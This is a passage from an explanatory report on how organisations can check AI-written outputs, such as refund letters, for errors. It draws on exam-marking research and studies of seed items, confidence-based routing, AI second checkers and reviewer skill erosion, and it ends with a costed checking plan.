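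*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) offers a useful way to vary how hard the errors are to spot. Its test includes a clean copy of each paper and three altered copies, which together contain subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error. Each altered copy has at most four errors, to keep it realistic. A one-page letter should probably have only one error.

Rhead and colleagues point out that examiners may agree perfectly on a seed item only because the student left the answer blank. An item on which they sometimes disagree can reveal more about their marking. For AI outputs, the best source of seed items is probably the AI's own past errors, which random audits and complaints will reveal.

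Checkers may also recognise seed items, for example because a planted refund does not match the total further down the page or the same unusual customer turns up twice. Staff should know that seeding takes place, as examiners do, but not which items are seeds. A manager can test whether staff recognise the seeds by asking them to guess which items they are, and should replace the seeds if staff guess better than chance.

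Seeding may improve the check as well as measure it, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. If 1% of real outputs are wrong, adding seed items at the rate above raises the share of wrong outputs in the queue to about 3.4%. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the seeding continues.

### Splitting the work by question

A strong first answer can make an examiner more generous to the rest of a script, which researchers call the halo effect. To avoid it, exam boards can send each question to a different examiner. Ofqual's 2014 literature review *Quality of marking* describes a study by Black and Curcin in which 12 examiners marked the same 50 scripts both as whole scripts and question by question. There was a halo effect only when they marked whole scripts. Splitting the scripts also removed the most extreme grading errors, though it did not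 make students more likely to get the right grade overall.

Marks for different questions agreed slightly less when examiners marked question by question. Ofqual took this as a possible sign of less consistent marking. But the halo effect makes marks within a script more alike, so removing it should reduce agreement somewhat.

The examiners thought marking one question at a time was faster but more boring, and they worried about lapses of attention. Some also valued seeing the whole script because it helped them follow a mistake that a student had carried from one answer to the next. Somebody also needs to read the whole of an AI output. If one person checks the amounts in a letter and another checks the legal wording, neither may notice that the first paragraph grants a refund and the third refuses it.

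An AI checker can carry over a first impression too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI to assess other AIs' criticisms of scientific papers. On one paper, the checker rated three similar criticisms as significant, giving almost the same reasons each time, while experts considered them only marginally significant. The study suggests assessing each criticism separately, or resetting the AI before each one.

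### Deciding which outputs people should check

Routing sends people the outputs where the AI is uncertain or an error would be serious, and accepts the rest without review. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested routing in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers had calibrated its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

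In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. When the AI was undecided, at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. The researchers used these thresholds to design the second stage, in which new participants each judged 40 statements under five arrangements.

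| Who decided | What people saw of the AI's probability | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nothing | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | The exact figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The exact figure | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the statements they received | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

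(The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody checked.)

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Sending people only the uncertain statements therefore did better than either the AI alone or people with its help, and took less than half as much human time as having people judge everything. Showing people the AI's exact figure for those uncertain statements made no clear difference, so an organisation can keep such checks blind with little loss.

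When people decided every case, hiding the AI's answer reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 68.9%. So where the law requires a person to make every decision, it is better to use a blind judgement to find disagreements with the AI than to treat it as the final answer.

People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI's rating was undecided.

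Agarwal and colleagues calculated that even the best possible combination of people's answers and the AI's probabilities would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely more than routing achieved. But people gave those answers after seeing the AI's probability, so the calculation can't show how much their views would have added if they had been asked first. The participants were members of the public judging short statements, and a better AI would be confident about more of those statements, so an organisation should find its own thresholds and check them again whenever the AI changes.

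Routing should take account of the stakes as well as the AI's confidence. A review is worth its cost if

chance of an error × share of errors corrected × harm from an error > cost of the review

If an output has a 1% chance of containing an error and a £2 review corrects 40% of errors, the review is worthwhile when an error would do more than £500 of harm. The cost of settling false alarms would raise that threshold.

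Williamson warns that an AI system's confidence does not necessarily reflect its accuracy, which is the main danger of routing outputs by confidence. The organisation needs to check a random sample of the outputs that routing lets through and compare error rates at different levels of confidence. If 5% of the outputs rated 99% certain are wrong, the threshold is unreliable. In Texas, the low-confidence rule missed more than half of the likely disagreements between the program and human scorers.

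In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, human reviewers could find kinds of error that the AI could not. Adding ordinary human review of the cases the AI had not flagged raised the number of jurisdictions reaching their target from 17 to 25 when the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, and from 21 to 27 when it flagged all of them.

### AI as the second checker

An AI can also check people's work. A person marks the script, an AI marks it separately, and a senior examiner reviews any large difference between their marks. Williamson says Ofqual particularly supports research into using AI for quality assurance in this way. A person still makes the final decision, and fatigue doesn't affect the AI's marking.

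The AI should not see the first mark either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers showed AI judges a randomly chosen score below the pass mark and presented it as a genuine earlier score. They concluded that such scores compromise the judges' independence.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) shows how to test an AI checker, in this case one that looked for mistakes in published AI papers. People verified every problem it reported in a random sample of 60 flagged papers to see how many were real. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in other papers to see how many it would miss. An AI that has learned from human marking can repeat the faults in that marking, so agreement with people is not enough to show that it is accurate.

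Relying on an AI checker may gradually erode the skills of the people who back it up. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. Changes in patients or effort could explain some of the decline. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%.

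They suggest borrowing from the rules for nuclear reactor operators in the United States, who must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. Reviewers could do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests and return under supervision if they fall short.

### A plan for 10,000 outputs and 500 hours

An organisation with 10,000 AI-written refund letters and 500 hours of checkers' time has three minutes per letter. If 200 letters (2%) are wrong, and checkers who read every letter catch 40% of the errors and get 80% of those corrected, they will catch 80 and get 64 corrected. They will have no way of knowing about the 120 they missed.

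The alternative below uses blind checks, seed items and a random audit. It rests on these assumptions, which an organisation should replace with its own figures:

- The riskiest 3,000 letters contain half of the errors. (In Texas, the 18% of short answers with the lowest confidence contained about 39% of the disagreements.)
- Working out a refund blind takes 6 minutes, catches 80% of errors and has a false alarm rate of 10%.
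- A second person needs 10 minutes to settle each disagreement, and corrects 80% of the errors that reach her.
- Preparing a seed item takes 15 minutes.

| Part of the plan | Hours | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Blind checks of the riskiest 3,000 letters | 300 | Catches about 80 of the 100 errors among them |
| Blind audit of 400 random letters from the other 7,000 | 40 | Catches 4 or 5 errors and tests the routing |
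| Settling about 414 disagreements | 69 | Separates about 85 errors from 329 false alarms |
| Preparing and checking 180 seed items, half with errors | 63 | Measures the catch rate |
| Tracing the causes of confirmed errors | 28 | Finds other letters with the same fault |

The plan corrects about 68 errors, not counting any that the tracing finds, so it does only slightly better than reading everything. Its main advantage is that the organisation can tell how well the check is working.

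If the team catches 72 of the 90 planted errors, its catch rate is 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. Individual rates are much less certain. If five checkers split the errors evenly, each would see about 18, and one who caught 14 could have a true catch rate from about 55% to 90%. The organisation would need to combine several batches before judging any one checker.

The audit gives only a rough estimate of how many errors the routing missed. If the checkers find 5 errors in the sample, and they catch 80% of the errors they see, there are probably about 110 among the 7,000 letters, but there could be as few as 35 or as many as 250. The audit would still reveal a serious failure, because if 5% of those letters were wrong, the checkers would expect to find about 16 errors in the sample.

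The seed items and the audit together take about 110 hours, including the time to settle disagreements from the audit. Spending those hours on more blind checks would correct only about five more errors. That would be a worse use of the time, because without the seed items nobody would notice if the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, which would leave about 25 more errors uncorrected in every batch.

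Routine checks become less worthwhile as the AI improves. If only 20 of the 10,000 letters were wrong, the same plan would correct about seven of them and take more than 70 hours per correction. Unless those errors were very harmful, the organisation could cut back the routine checks and keep the audit, with enough seed items to test whether its checkers would still notice an error.
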